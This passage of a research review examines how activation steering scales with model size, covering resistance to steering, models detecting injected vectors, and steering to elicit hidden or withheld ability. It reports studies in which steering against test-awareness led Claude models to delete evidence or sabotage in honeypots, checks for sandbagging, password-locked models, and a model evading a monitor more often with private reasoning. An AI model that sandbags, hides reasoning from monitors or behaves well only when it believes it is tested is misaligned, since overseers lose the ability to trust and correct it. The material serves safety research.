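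A sudden response to steering can have a simpler cause. In the tool-choice experiment, a small increase in the multiplier took the 4B Gemma 3 model from switching none of its tool calls to switching nearly all of them, even though the vector was added at the last layer, where no later layers could form regions. The model writes whichever tool name has the highest score, so its choice changes as soon as a different name scores highest.

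### Larger models may represent more concepts cleanly

A contrastive vector includes some unrelated differences between its two sets of examples. If a larger model stores a concept along a more consistent direction, its vector should contain more of the concept and less of these differences. Steering at the same relative strength would then have more of the wanted effect, do less damage, and work for more concepts. Of the four explanations, only this one predicts a wider usable range in larger models.

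In Billa's results on the Pythia models, larger models represented more concepts readably, but their response to steering did not increase steadily with size.

For simple concepts, small models may already have good enough representations. Wu, Zhao and Chen could estimate the latitude and longitude of cities from the activations of all 17 models they tested, from 0.6B to 72B. Every model also had single neurons that tracked the size of a number, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.98 on new examples. Larger models might have a clearer advantage on harder concepts.

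A model can represent a concept without steering on that representation being effective. When Wu, Zhao and Chen increased the activation of the neuron that responded most selectively to a concept, the text got worse and the concept did not appear, although steering with a vector across the whole residual stream did produce it. Similarly, the backtracking direction existed in base Llama 3.1 8B, but steering with it changed behaviour only in the distilled model.

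### Recovering from steering in the middle of an answer

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence of resistance in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, presented at ICML. They steered models towards topics unrelated to the question and counted how often a model stopped, said it had gone wrong and gave a better answer while the steering vector was still being added.

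1. They asked one of 38 everyday questions, such as how to add two fractions or fold a fitted sheet.
2. They picked a direction at random from a sparse autoencoder. They left out directions that were already active on that question, and directions with abstract labels.
3. They added the direction to the stream at every token of the answer. They set the strength separately for each direction, so that the first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Without steering, the models scored 88 to 92.
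4. Claude 4.5 Haiku split each response into attempts wherever the model explicitly started again, and scored each attempt from 0 to 100.

In one example, Llama 3.3 70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while a vector pushed it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. Its score rose from 0 to 75, though the new explanation still mentioned an irrelevant law of optics.

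When steered, Llama 3.3 70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 responses and improved it in about half of those, a recovery rate of 3.8%. Llama 3.1 8B and the 2B, 9B and 27B Gemma 2 models restarted in at most 1.2% of responses and recovered in under 1%. Without steering, no model restarted its answer in any of 7,892 responses.

Activation size cannot easily explain the difference, because steering strength was calibrated by its effect on the answers. The source of the vectors does not seem to matter either. Vectors built from random Wikipedia articles had a recovery rate of 3.6% in the 70B model, though that is only about 10 of 278 responses.

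Recovery depends on steering strength. With one strength applied to all directions, the 70B model's recovery rate peaked at 1.0%, slightly below the calibrated level. Weaker steering left little to correct, and stronger steering made the text too repetitive to recover.

#### How much comes from the text already written?

A model could correct itself by reading its own off-topic words, without any sensitivity to the vector. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues had the unsteered 70B model continue from the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers. It corrected itself in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same prompts. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered model's. So the off-topic text is enough to prompt a correction, and the vector makes the model less likely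 to attempt one and less likely to succeed when it does.

Staying on topic after the correction is harder to explain this way. The researchers compared three continuations, all under steering, of 447 responses in which the 70B model had recovered.

| What was scored | Average relevance score |
|---|---|
| A continuation with no earlier text | 8.7 |
| A continuation after on-topic text of matching length, written without steering | 30.4 |
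| The model's own text after it corrected itself | 54.5 |

On-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement from 8.7 to 54.5. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the other half could come from the wording of the correction or from internal mechanisms. Selection probably also explains some of it, because the last row includes only responses that had already improved, whereas the second row includes all new continuations, both good and bad.

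There is some evidence that the model's internal processing contributes to recovery. The researchers found 26 autoencoder directions whose activity differed between matched and mismatched answers. Switching them off cut the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off 26 random directions with similar activity did not reduce it. On 20 new questions, they report reductions of 30% to 45%, but their own figures show a smaller drop for the full set, from 5.0% to 3.8%. That is about 12 responses falling to 9, a difference that could easily be chance.

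#### Does recovery depend on size?

McKenzie and colleagues state that they cannot separate the effects of scale, architecture and training. The 70B model is the only one above 27B, and the two Llama models come from different releases. The three Gemma 2 models span a thirteenfold range in size, and each recovered in fewer than 1% of responses.

The choice of layer also favoured recovery in the 70B model. The researchers steered it 41% of the way through its layers, compared with 59% for the 8B Llama and 48% to 62% for the Gemma models. This left about 47 layers after the vector in the 70B model and 13 in the 8B one. The researchers chose the 70B model's layer after seeing that it gave clearer recoveries than the layer the autoencoder was trained on, and suggest that adding the vector earlier leaves more computation to correct for it. They acknowledge that this choice could bias the result.

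Two further tests suggest that a model's ability to recover does not depend on size alone. Telling the 70B model to stop and get back on track if it went off-topic raised its recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%, and the instruction had a larger effect in larger models. Training Llama 3.1 8B on written examples of self-correction made it start again more often, but the share of attempts that succeeded stayed the same.

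The counting method misses silent recovery, where a model returns to the question without saying so. A broader judge gave high scores to responses that human raters scored low, so it was not used for the results. Differences in how often models say "wait" could therefore explain part of the gap.

McKenzie and colleagues say their finding is consistent with the decline in refusal steering in Llama 2. But the Llama 2 test recorded the probability of a single answer, before the model had written any text to correct. A recovery rate of 3.8% is also too small to make steering much weaker on average.

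### Steering Gemma 3 towards false facts

The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* (2026) describes a small experiment that found a narrower range of usable steering strengths in larger models. Claude steered Gemma 3 models of different sizes towards the wrong answer "owl" to the question "What type of bird is a caracara?" (it is a falcon). The steering vector was the activation at "owl" minus the activation at "hawk" in the sentence "The caracara is a(n) owl/hawk". At each strength, the experiment recorded how often the answer contained "owl" and how many of five simple Python problems the model got wrong.

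The smaller models gave the wrong answer at steering strengths that left much of their coding ability intact. The larger models became incoherent before they began to answer "owl". Two more questions, about Australia's capital and a planet, were tested only on the three smallest models. The usable range of strengths again shrank with model size, and the planet question was the easiest to steer.

The difference is probably not just the result of one badly chosen steering strength, because the experiment covered many. But the test may be measuring how well each model knows the fact. The same shift in logits changes a firmly held answer much less than a weakly held one. A shift of 4 lowers a model's confidence in the right answer from 88% to 12%, but from 99.97% only to 98%. Larger models usually know more facts, so they would need stronger steering, which would do more damage elsewhere.

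The caracara vector also compares two wrong answers, so it doesn't directly steer the model away from "falcon". The vectors for the other two questions contrast the wrong answer with the right one. The author suggests that larger models store facts more redundantly and across more layers, which is similar to the self-repair explanation.

Rivera and Africa ran a larger test of the same kind, steering models towards a specific wrong answer on 150 factual questions at six strengths. On average, Qwen 2.5 gave that answer in 24.2% of cases at 7B and 21.2% at 32B, a small drop for a model more than four times the size. However, their score counts how often steering succeeded, so the larger model could still have a narrower range of usable strengths despite the similar average.

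The forum post describes its result as a warning that needs better experiments. It attributes the overall difficulty mostly to the choice of false facts, and perhaps to a lack of skill at steering, but describes the difference between model sizes as worrying.

Several commenters replied that better vectors may keep pace with larger models. One argued that activations in larger models may follow more complicated shapes, so adding a simple vector pushes them somewhere unnatural, and a more precise method could avoid this. The author agreed that this was possible, but worried that steering would then work only as long as researchers kept finding better methods. Another commenter had developed a method that adjusts the model's weights along selected directions, and reported no clear limit with size on Gemma 3 models from 270M to 12B. That is encouraging, but it is the developer's own result,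 and larger models weren't tested. A third commenter thought models resist steering because of self-repair, which they linked to dropout. McGrath and colleagues also found self-repair without dropout, which is evidence against that link.

### Can models detect steering?

A model that can tell when someone is steering it might respond differently to the vector. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can detect steering. He told the model that he might inject a thought into its activations, added a vector for a word such as "dust" or "poetry", and asked whether it detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word and named the concept.

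Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The same vectors did not make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so they did not simply bias it towards saying yes. Random vectors worked less well, succeeding in 9 of 100 trials at a much higher strength.

#### Post-training and detection

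Base models failed Lindsey's test of whether a model can detect an injection. They often reported injections when there were none, and none of them detected real injections at a higher rate than they reported false ones. Among post-trained models, versions trained to avoid refusing requests sometimes did better and sometimes gave many false alarms.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested four checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B, from the base model through supervised tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, to find the training stage at which the ability appears. It first appeared after preference tuning, when false alarms fell to about zero while some real detections remained. Preference tuning applied directly to the base model also produced a modest ability, so the supervised stage is not required.

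Post-training can also hide a model's ability to detect injected vectors. In Gemma 3 27B, removing the refusal direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The researchers suggest that models trained to deny having thoughts also deny noticing injected ones. Training one added bias vector raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs of an earlier injection in the internal predictions of Qwen 32B and two larger models, though these signs weakened in the final layers. A model's activations may therefore contain a trace of the vector even when the model denies noticing it.

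#### Size and detection

Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models in Lindsey's study, but among the other Claude models, performance did not closely follow capability. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Qwen3 235B detected injections more often than Gemma 3 27B. The two models belong to different families, so size may not be the reason.

The yes-or-no question of whether a model detects an injected thought also works badly in small models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B this question and others, such as whether the moon is made of green cheese. Steering raised the score for "yes" by almost exactly the same amount on both kinds of question (r = 0.999).

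They replaced this with a test in which the model must say which of several sentences received the vector. With five sentences, where guessing gives 20%, Llama models at their best settings scored no better than chance at 1B, about 65% at 3B and about 88% at 8B. The trend was much weaker when averaged over all layers and strengths, with the three models scoring 9.6%, 14.4% and 16.8% on a ten-sentence version where guessing gives 10%.

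Rivera and Africa found no consistent effect of size before training. They then trained seven instruction-tuned models to report injected concepts and tested them on concepts left out of training.

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% |
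| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% |

Before training, detection rose with size in Qwen and fell in Llama. After training, the larger model did better in both families. Training changed the results far more than size did, and the trained 9B Gemma model outperformed the trained 70B Llama.

#### What a detection means

Researchers disagree about how much these reports show. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that a Qwen and a Llama model could detect an injection but mostly guessed at the concept. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises the possibility that a model is reacting to something irregular in its processing without representing its own state. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) traces the reports to a small set of attention heads that recurs in three model families, and argues that detecting an internal change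 can count as introspection under certain conditions. Whichever view is right, the practical question for steering is whether detecting the vector helps a model resist it.

In the one direct test, training did not help models resist steering. Rivera and Africa steered five of their trained models towards wrong answers, and all five gave the wrong answer more often than before training, by 4 to 25 percentage points. At the highest steering strength, 55% of the untrained Qwen 32B model's answers were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent, but more of their fluent answers were wrong.

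The training also damaged the models, which makes this result harder to interpret. Gemma 2 9B had the largest increase in wrong answers, but training had also lowered its MMLU score from 73.9% to 51.1% and its GSM8K score from 82.8% to 13.0%. A model that has lost that much ability may be easier to steer whether or not it can detect the vector. Testing models that detect steering without extra training would separate the effect of detection from the effect of this damage, but their low detection rates would require a much larger experiment.

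## What does the evidence predict for eliciting ability from frontier models?

Steering will probably add little to the benchmark scores of frontier models, unless something such as refusal is suppressing an ability. There is little direct evidence. Vitenko's method shortened the reasoning of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but lowered its score on competition mathematics by 5.6 points. Anthropic steered one of its Claude models on two biology tests and found no significant change in the scores. Neither experiment used vectors trained to produce correct answers, which gave the largest gains in small models, so a gain at frontier scale is still possible.

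### A capability test on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes using steering to look for sandbagging, which means scoring badly on purpose. A model might sandbag on a test of dangerous abilities to avoid the extra safeguards that a high score would trigger.

The researchers tested Opus 4.6 on two parts of LAB-Bench, a multiple-choice test of practical biology. ProtocolQA covers laboratory procedures, and Cloning Scenarios covers the steps in copying DNA. They subtracted vectors that represent being tested, and then vectors that represent refusing. If the model had been holding back for either reason, its scores should have risen, but neither changed significantly.

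This is weak evidence about elicitation in general, partly because the test had little room to show a gain. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 90.7% on ProtocolQA and 75.8% on Cloning Scenarios, according to Anthropic's card for it. The public version of Cloning Scenarios has only 33 questions, so a single run at that score has a standard error of about 7 points.

The steering may also have left the model's unspoken awareness of being tested largely intact. Anthropic checked for this in a different test, a blackmail scenario, using an activation oracle (a model that describes another model's activations in words). According to the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, steering made the model mention being tested less often but had little effect on its unspoken awareness. A model that was silently sandbagging could therefore have continued to sandbag under steering.

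### Steering against test-awareness

Anthropic mostly steers its models to find out how much of their good behaviour depends on recognising a test. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes an experiment with 100 honeypots, invented situations that give the model a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 said the situation looked like a test in over 80% of cases and did nothing wrong in any of them.

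The researchers picked 14 directions that might represent the idea of a test. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four were contrastive vectors, such as the activation on a statement that the Assistant is being tested minus the activation on a statement that it is having a conversation. They subtracted one direction at a time, at every token.

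All 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Some also led to misconduct, and the most effective ones did so in 8–9% of the honeypots. Ten random autoencoder directions of the same length led to none, so the misconduct was not just an effect of perturbing the model. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots without steering.

The table also lists the other tests of this kind, including those Anthropic reported in April 2026 on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In the behavioural audits, another model plays out scenarios with Claude and a grader scores Claude's conduct.

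| Model | Test | Without steering | With steering against test-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 100 honeypots | 0% misconduct | Up to 8–9% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 50 research-sabotage prompts | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Financial crimes | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Behavioural audits | Low | Moderate rise, mainly from one of four vectors |
| Opus 4.6 | Research sabotage, framing for crimes, blackmail | Near 0% | Near 0% |
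| Mythos Preview (early version) | Behavioural audits | Low | Moderate rise, mainly in helping users with misuse |

These effects are real but modest, and they depend heavily on the scenario and to some extent on the training stage. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 responded more strongly to the same steering, and in some cases it misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that later training improved the model's behaviour in ways unrelated to recognising tests. Part of the difference could also arise because the earlier snapshot already misbehaved occasionally before steering.

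For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic set the steering strength at 0.1 times the average length of the activations in the middle layer, roughly the highest strength that kept garbled output negligible. Wu, Zhao and Chen used strengths of 0.5 to 2 on models of up to 72 billion parameters, but they steered a single layer. Anthropic's vectors cover every layer, so their effects add up. The two figures therefore don't show that larger models have a narrower usable range, and Anthropic does not publish the parameter counts needed to place its models on a size curve.

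### Why a change in behaviour is not a gain in ability

Sonnet 4.5 could already delete files without steering, and steering changed whether it did. A vector can raise the rate of misconduct just by making an available action more likely, which it can do by making the model think less. In one steered response, the model deleted incriminating files without the reasoning it usually writes in such cases. Anthropic notes that steering may have degraded the model's reasoning, in which case the measured effect came from a loss of ability.

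Scores on hard problems are much easier to disrupt, because few answers are right and most disturbances lead away from them. The system-card results therefore show that frontier models still respond to steering, but they provide little evidence about whether steering could help those models solve more problems.

Steering a behaviour can raise a model's score on an ability test when that behaviour lowers the score. If a model could answer a chemistry question correctly but refuses, a vector that stops the refusal will raise its score without adding any knowledge.

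### Steering compared with prompting

An elicitation method is useful only if it beats a good prompt, which takes little effort to try. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, compares steering with prompting as ways to make Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters express each of 500 concepts. It scores each answer for how well it expresses the concept, how relevant it is to the request and how fluent it is. Prompting scored higher overall in the original results.

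In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) outperformed prompting at both sizes with A-PSR, a learned method that imitates a prompt's effect on the model's activations. A-PSR varies the steering strength from token to token and acts at every layer. It did better than prompting because its answers expressed the concept more strongly, but at 2B they were also noticeably less relevant.

The loss of relevance matters more on a broader test. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and also measured damage to knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, safety and truthfulness. At both sizes, no activation-steering method had a stronger effect than prompting without also doing more damage overall. The table shows four of the methods on the 2B model, with every change measured on a scale from 0 to 2.

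| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| One contrastive vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A-PSR elicits the concept more strongly than the prompt does but reduces relevance over four times as much. The contrastive vector is worse than the prompt on every measure.

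The comparison barely changes with model size. Across the whole test, A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.20 points at 2B and 1.30 at 9B, with composite damage scores of 0.11 and 0.12. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Yang and colleagues applied the single-layer methods at layer 20 in both models, which is about 80% of the way through the 2B model and halfway through the 9B one.

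At 70 billion parameters, there is evidence about how steering damages a model's abilities, but none comparing steering with prompting. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a method called StTP on Llama 3.3 70B. When steering towards honesty, StTP changes only the tokens whose activations fall on the dishonest side of a boundary between honest and dishonest text. In this model, ordinary neutral tokens also fell on the dishonest side, so StTP steered text that needed no correction, and the MMLU score dropped by 16 points. Steering towards compassion with the same method left the model's abilities largely intact. The safety of a conditional method therefore depends on its condition, which has to be checked again in each model.

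Some results favour steering. *Steer Like the LLM* reports that models consistently followed instructions better with a prompt and steering than with the prompt alone, although some became less coherent. Yang and colleagues found that steering weakly in some directions slightly improved scores unrelated to the target concept, and that reversing the direction removed or reversed the improvement. This could be a small elicitation effect, but it does not show that anyone could pick the helpful direction in advance.

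The strongest evidence for steering comes from a reasoning task. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models can judge an argument's logic without being swayed by its content. For example, "all wheeled things fly, bicycles have wheels, so bicycles fly" is valid even though its conclusion is false. The score penalises models that judge by plausibility. The results on English arguments were as follows.

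| Model | Steering | Prompt to reason step by step | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.0 | 81.7 | 98.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.3 | 69.9 | 98.8 |

Steering beat the step-by-step prompt by 13 and 28 points and came close to fine-tuning. The models seem to have been able to follow the logic, but their beliefs about the world interfered. The same steering sharply lowered scores on factual questions because it suppresses the content those questions depend on. It is a good tool for removing one known interference on one kind of task. The step-by-step prompt is a weak baseline here, since it does not tell the model to ignore plausibility.

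### Carrying a vector from chat to agent tasks

Developers increasingly test frontier models as agents that call tools and work through many steps, but experimenters usually tune a steering vector on single questions in a chat. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) measured how the effect of steering changes between these two settings. The study steered six models with 3 to 12 billion parameters towards or away from refusing requests. Each model answered 200 items both in a chat and as an agent with dummy tools, at a range of steering strengths.

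Each setting gives a curve of effect against strength. Pinto summarises the curve by its midpoint, the strength that gives half the full effect. The table covers the cases that passed the study's checks. Strength units differ by model, so only the last column can be compared between rows.

| Model | Steered | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint as agent | Strength needed as agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Towards refusal | 4.8 | 5.9 | 21% more |
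| Qwen 2.5 3B | Towards refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 | About the same |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Towards refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 | 37% less |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Away from refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 | 64% less |
| OLMo 2 7B | Away from refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 | 31% less |
| Gemma 3 12B | Towards refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 | 38% less |

Most of the models needed weaker steering when acting as agents. The increase for Llama is less certain, because its confidence interval includes zero when Pinto restricts the range of steering strengths. There is no clear pattern with model size.

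A test at a single strength can give the wrong answer even when the underlying shift is simple. Suppose the effect at strength α is

1 / (1 + (m/α)⁴)

where m is the midpoint (the exponent 4 is invented). With Llama's midpoints, a strength of 4 gives an effect of 32% in chat and 18% as an agent, so the vector seems to lose almost half its power. A strength of 9 gives 92% and 85%, so it seems to transfer almost perfectly. Pinto found this pattern in the real data. In all five cases scored for it, the vector looked stronger in the agent at some strengths and weaker at others.

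Two of Pinto's eight cases failed the checks. In one, OLMo 2 7B became incoherent at high strengths when steered towards refusal as an agent, and the fitted curve then put the midpoint far too high. The study is also a single-author preprint and measures refusal rather than ability. Its chat prompt contains a sentence encouraging compliance that the agent prompt lacks.

Anthropic similarly had to lower the steering strength on Sonnet 4.5 for multi-turn audits because the strength used on the honeypots damaged the model. An evaluator who tuned a vector's strength in chat could therefore steer too strongly in an agent test, see the score fall, and wrongly conclude that the agent had no hidden ability.

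### When a score should rise

Steering raises a score when it rescues more answers than it spoils. Let U be the unsteered score in percent, and W the percentage of questions that the model could answer with its present weights but gets wrong. If steering rescues a fraction r of those questions and spoils a fraction d of the answers that were right, then

gain in points = rW − dU

In an invented example, a weak model has U = 40 and W = 30, and a strong one has U = 80 and W = 5. With r = 0.5 and d = 0.02 in both, steering gains the weak model 14.2 points and the strong one 0.9. Steering rescues and spoils answers at the same rates in both models, but the strong one has fewer answers to rescue and more to spoil. Its 0.9-point gain is also hard to detect. Steering changes the strong model's result on 4.1% of questions, so a test would need about 2,000 questions for the gain to reach two standard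 errors.

One reason to expect gains is that r can be large. Learned vectors reproduced most of the benefit of reinforcement learning in models of up to 8 billion parameters, and contrastive vectors still changed the output at 72 billion. The tests on larger models used vectors built to shorten reasoning, reduce test-awareness or prevent refusals, so they provide little evidence about vectors built to raise accuracy. Developers also know of abilities that they have not brought out. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic says the model was clearly under-elicited on a test of whether it can misbehave rarely enough to escape detection.

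The case against is that W is probably small by the time a developer has finished. Much of steering's gain in base models came from answering in the right format, working in steps and avoiding random errors, which post-training already teaches. On harder problems, steering also reproduced a smaller share of the benefit of reasoning training. According to the Opus 4.5 card, before Anthropic reports a score on dangerous abilities, it gives the model tools, rewrites prompts after studying failures, turns on extended thinking, and uses a "helpful-only" version trained without the usual safeguards. It generally reports the highest score from any version.

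Letting a model reason in private can raise its score by a lot. Opus 4.6 completed a hidden harmful task without alerting a monitor in 18% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning, and in 46% when the model had a private scratchpad. Without private reasoning, Opus 4.5 passed a version of the rare-misbehaviour test only at trivially small scales, but when it could reason in private it succeeded 63% of the time over 1,000 uses. Steering has produced no comparable gain in a model already trained to reason.

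The case against steering is stronger for abilities that a model is free to use than for abilities it withholds. People have spent years developing prompts and training to use the first kind, while post-training is often why a model withholds the second.

### Ability present but unused

Steering should raise frontier models' scores only slightly above what good prompting achieves. In a reasoning-trained model with more than 100 billion parameters, training one vector per layer on correct answers should add less than 3 points to the score from the best of several prompts, measured on at least 2,000 new questions with the same token limit. Learned vectors added about 3 points to the score of the instruction-tuned 7B Qwen model. A gain of 5 points or more, repeated on a second kind of test, would refute this prediction.

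The token limit matters because a steering vector can also raise a score by making the model reason for longer, and a larger limit would have the same effect without steering.

The same explanation predicts that steering should help a base model more than the reasoning-trained version of it, because the base model has more unused ability. DeepSeek has released both DeepSeek-R1 and its base model, so outside researchers can test this. If steering helped both models equally after careful prompting of the base model, the idea that post-training leaves less for steering to add would be wrong.

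An exception could occur where a habit interferes with one type of problem, as beliefs did with logical arguments. Steering might then add 10 points or more on that type while lowering the average on all other problems, so an experimenter should report both scores.

### Ability withheld

Refusals are the most promising target. When Anthropic compared successive training snapshots of Opus 4.6 on about 200 tasks, scores on eight tasks fell during training. On three of these, which concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the later snapshots refused to answer, but the helpful-only version scored highly. The difference in scores measures how much ability the later snapshots withheld.

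On tasks like these, steering the released model away from refusal should close more than half of the gap to the helpful-only version. This prediction would be wrong if steering closed less than half of the gap after a search over layers and strengths. The LAB-Bench result does not test the prediction, because it gives no sign that Opus 4.6 was refusing those questions.

Deliberate hiding of ability is harder to study because nobody knows the model's true score. Researchers therefore train a model to answer badly unless the prompt contains a password, and use its score with the password as the target for elicitation methods. In tests on small open-weight models trained this way, fine-tuning on correct answers has recovered the hidden ability most reliably. Prompting has often worked on multiple-choice questions, and steering has generally done worse than either.

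At frontier scale, a steering vector built without the password should recover less of the hidden score than fine-tuning on a few hundred correct answers. This prediction would be wrong if steering matched fine-tuning in several locked models above 70 billion parameters. It might, because a password lock is an on-off switch, much like refusal, and a single direction could be enough to flip it. But that direction is hard to find without examples of the unlocked behaviour.

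Recovery from steering, as seen in Llama 3.3 70B, is probably too rare to change these predictions. But the predictions do not cover a model that hides its ability on purpose and also detects steering.

### Ability absent

If a model lacks an ability, W is zero and only the damage from steering remains in the formula, so steering should not raise the score except by improving answer format or guessing. The LLaMA-7B result is consistent with this prediction, since the truthfulness vector never got the model to give the right name for a lesser-known person.

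An experimenter can test this with questions whose answers a model cannot know, such as the results of events after its training data ends. The experimenter would train the vectors on half the questions and test them on the other half. The multiple-choice options should be equally plausible, so that a vector cannot raise accuracy by favoring the kinds of answer that tend to be right. Any repeated gain above chance would refute the prediction. It would also undermine the use of learned vectors as evidence of hidden ability, because the vector could have supplied the knowledge itself.
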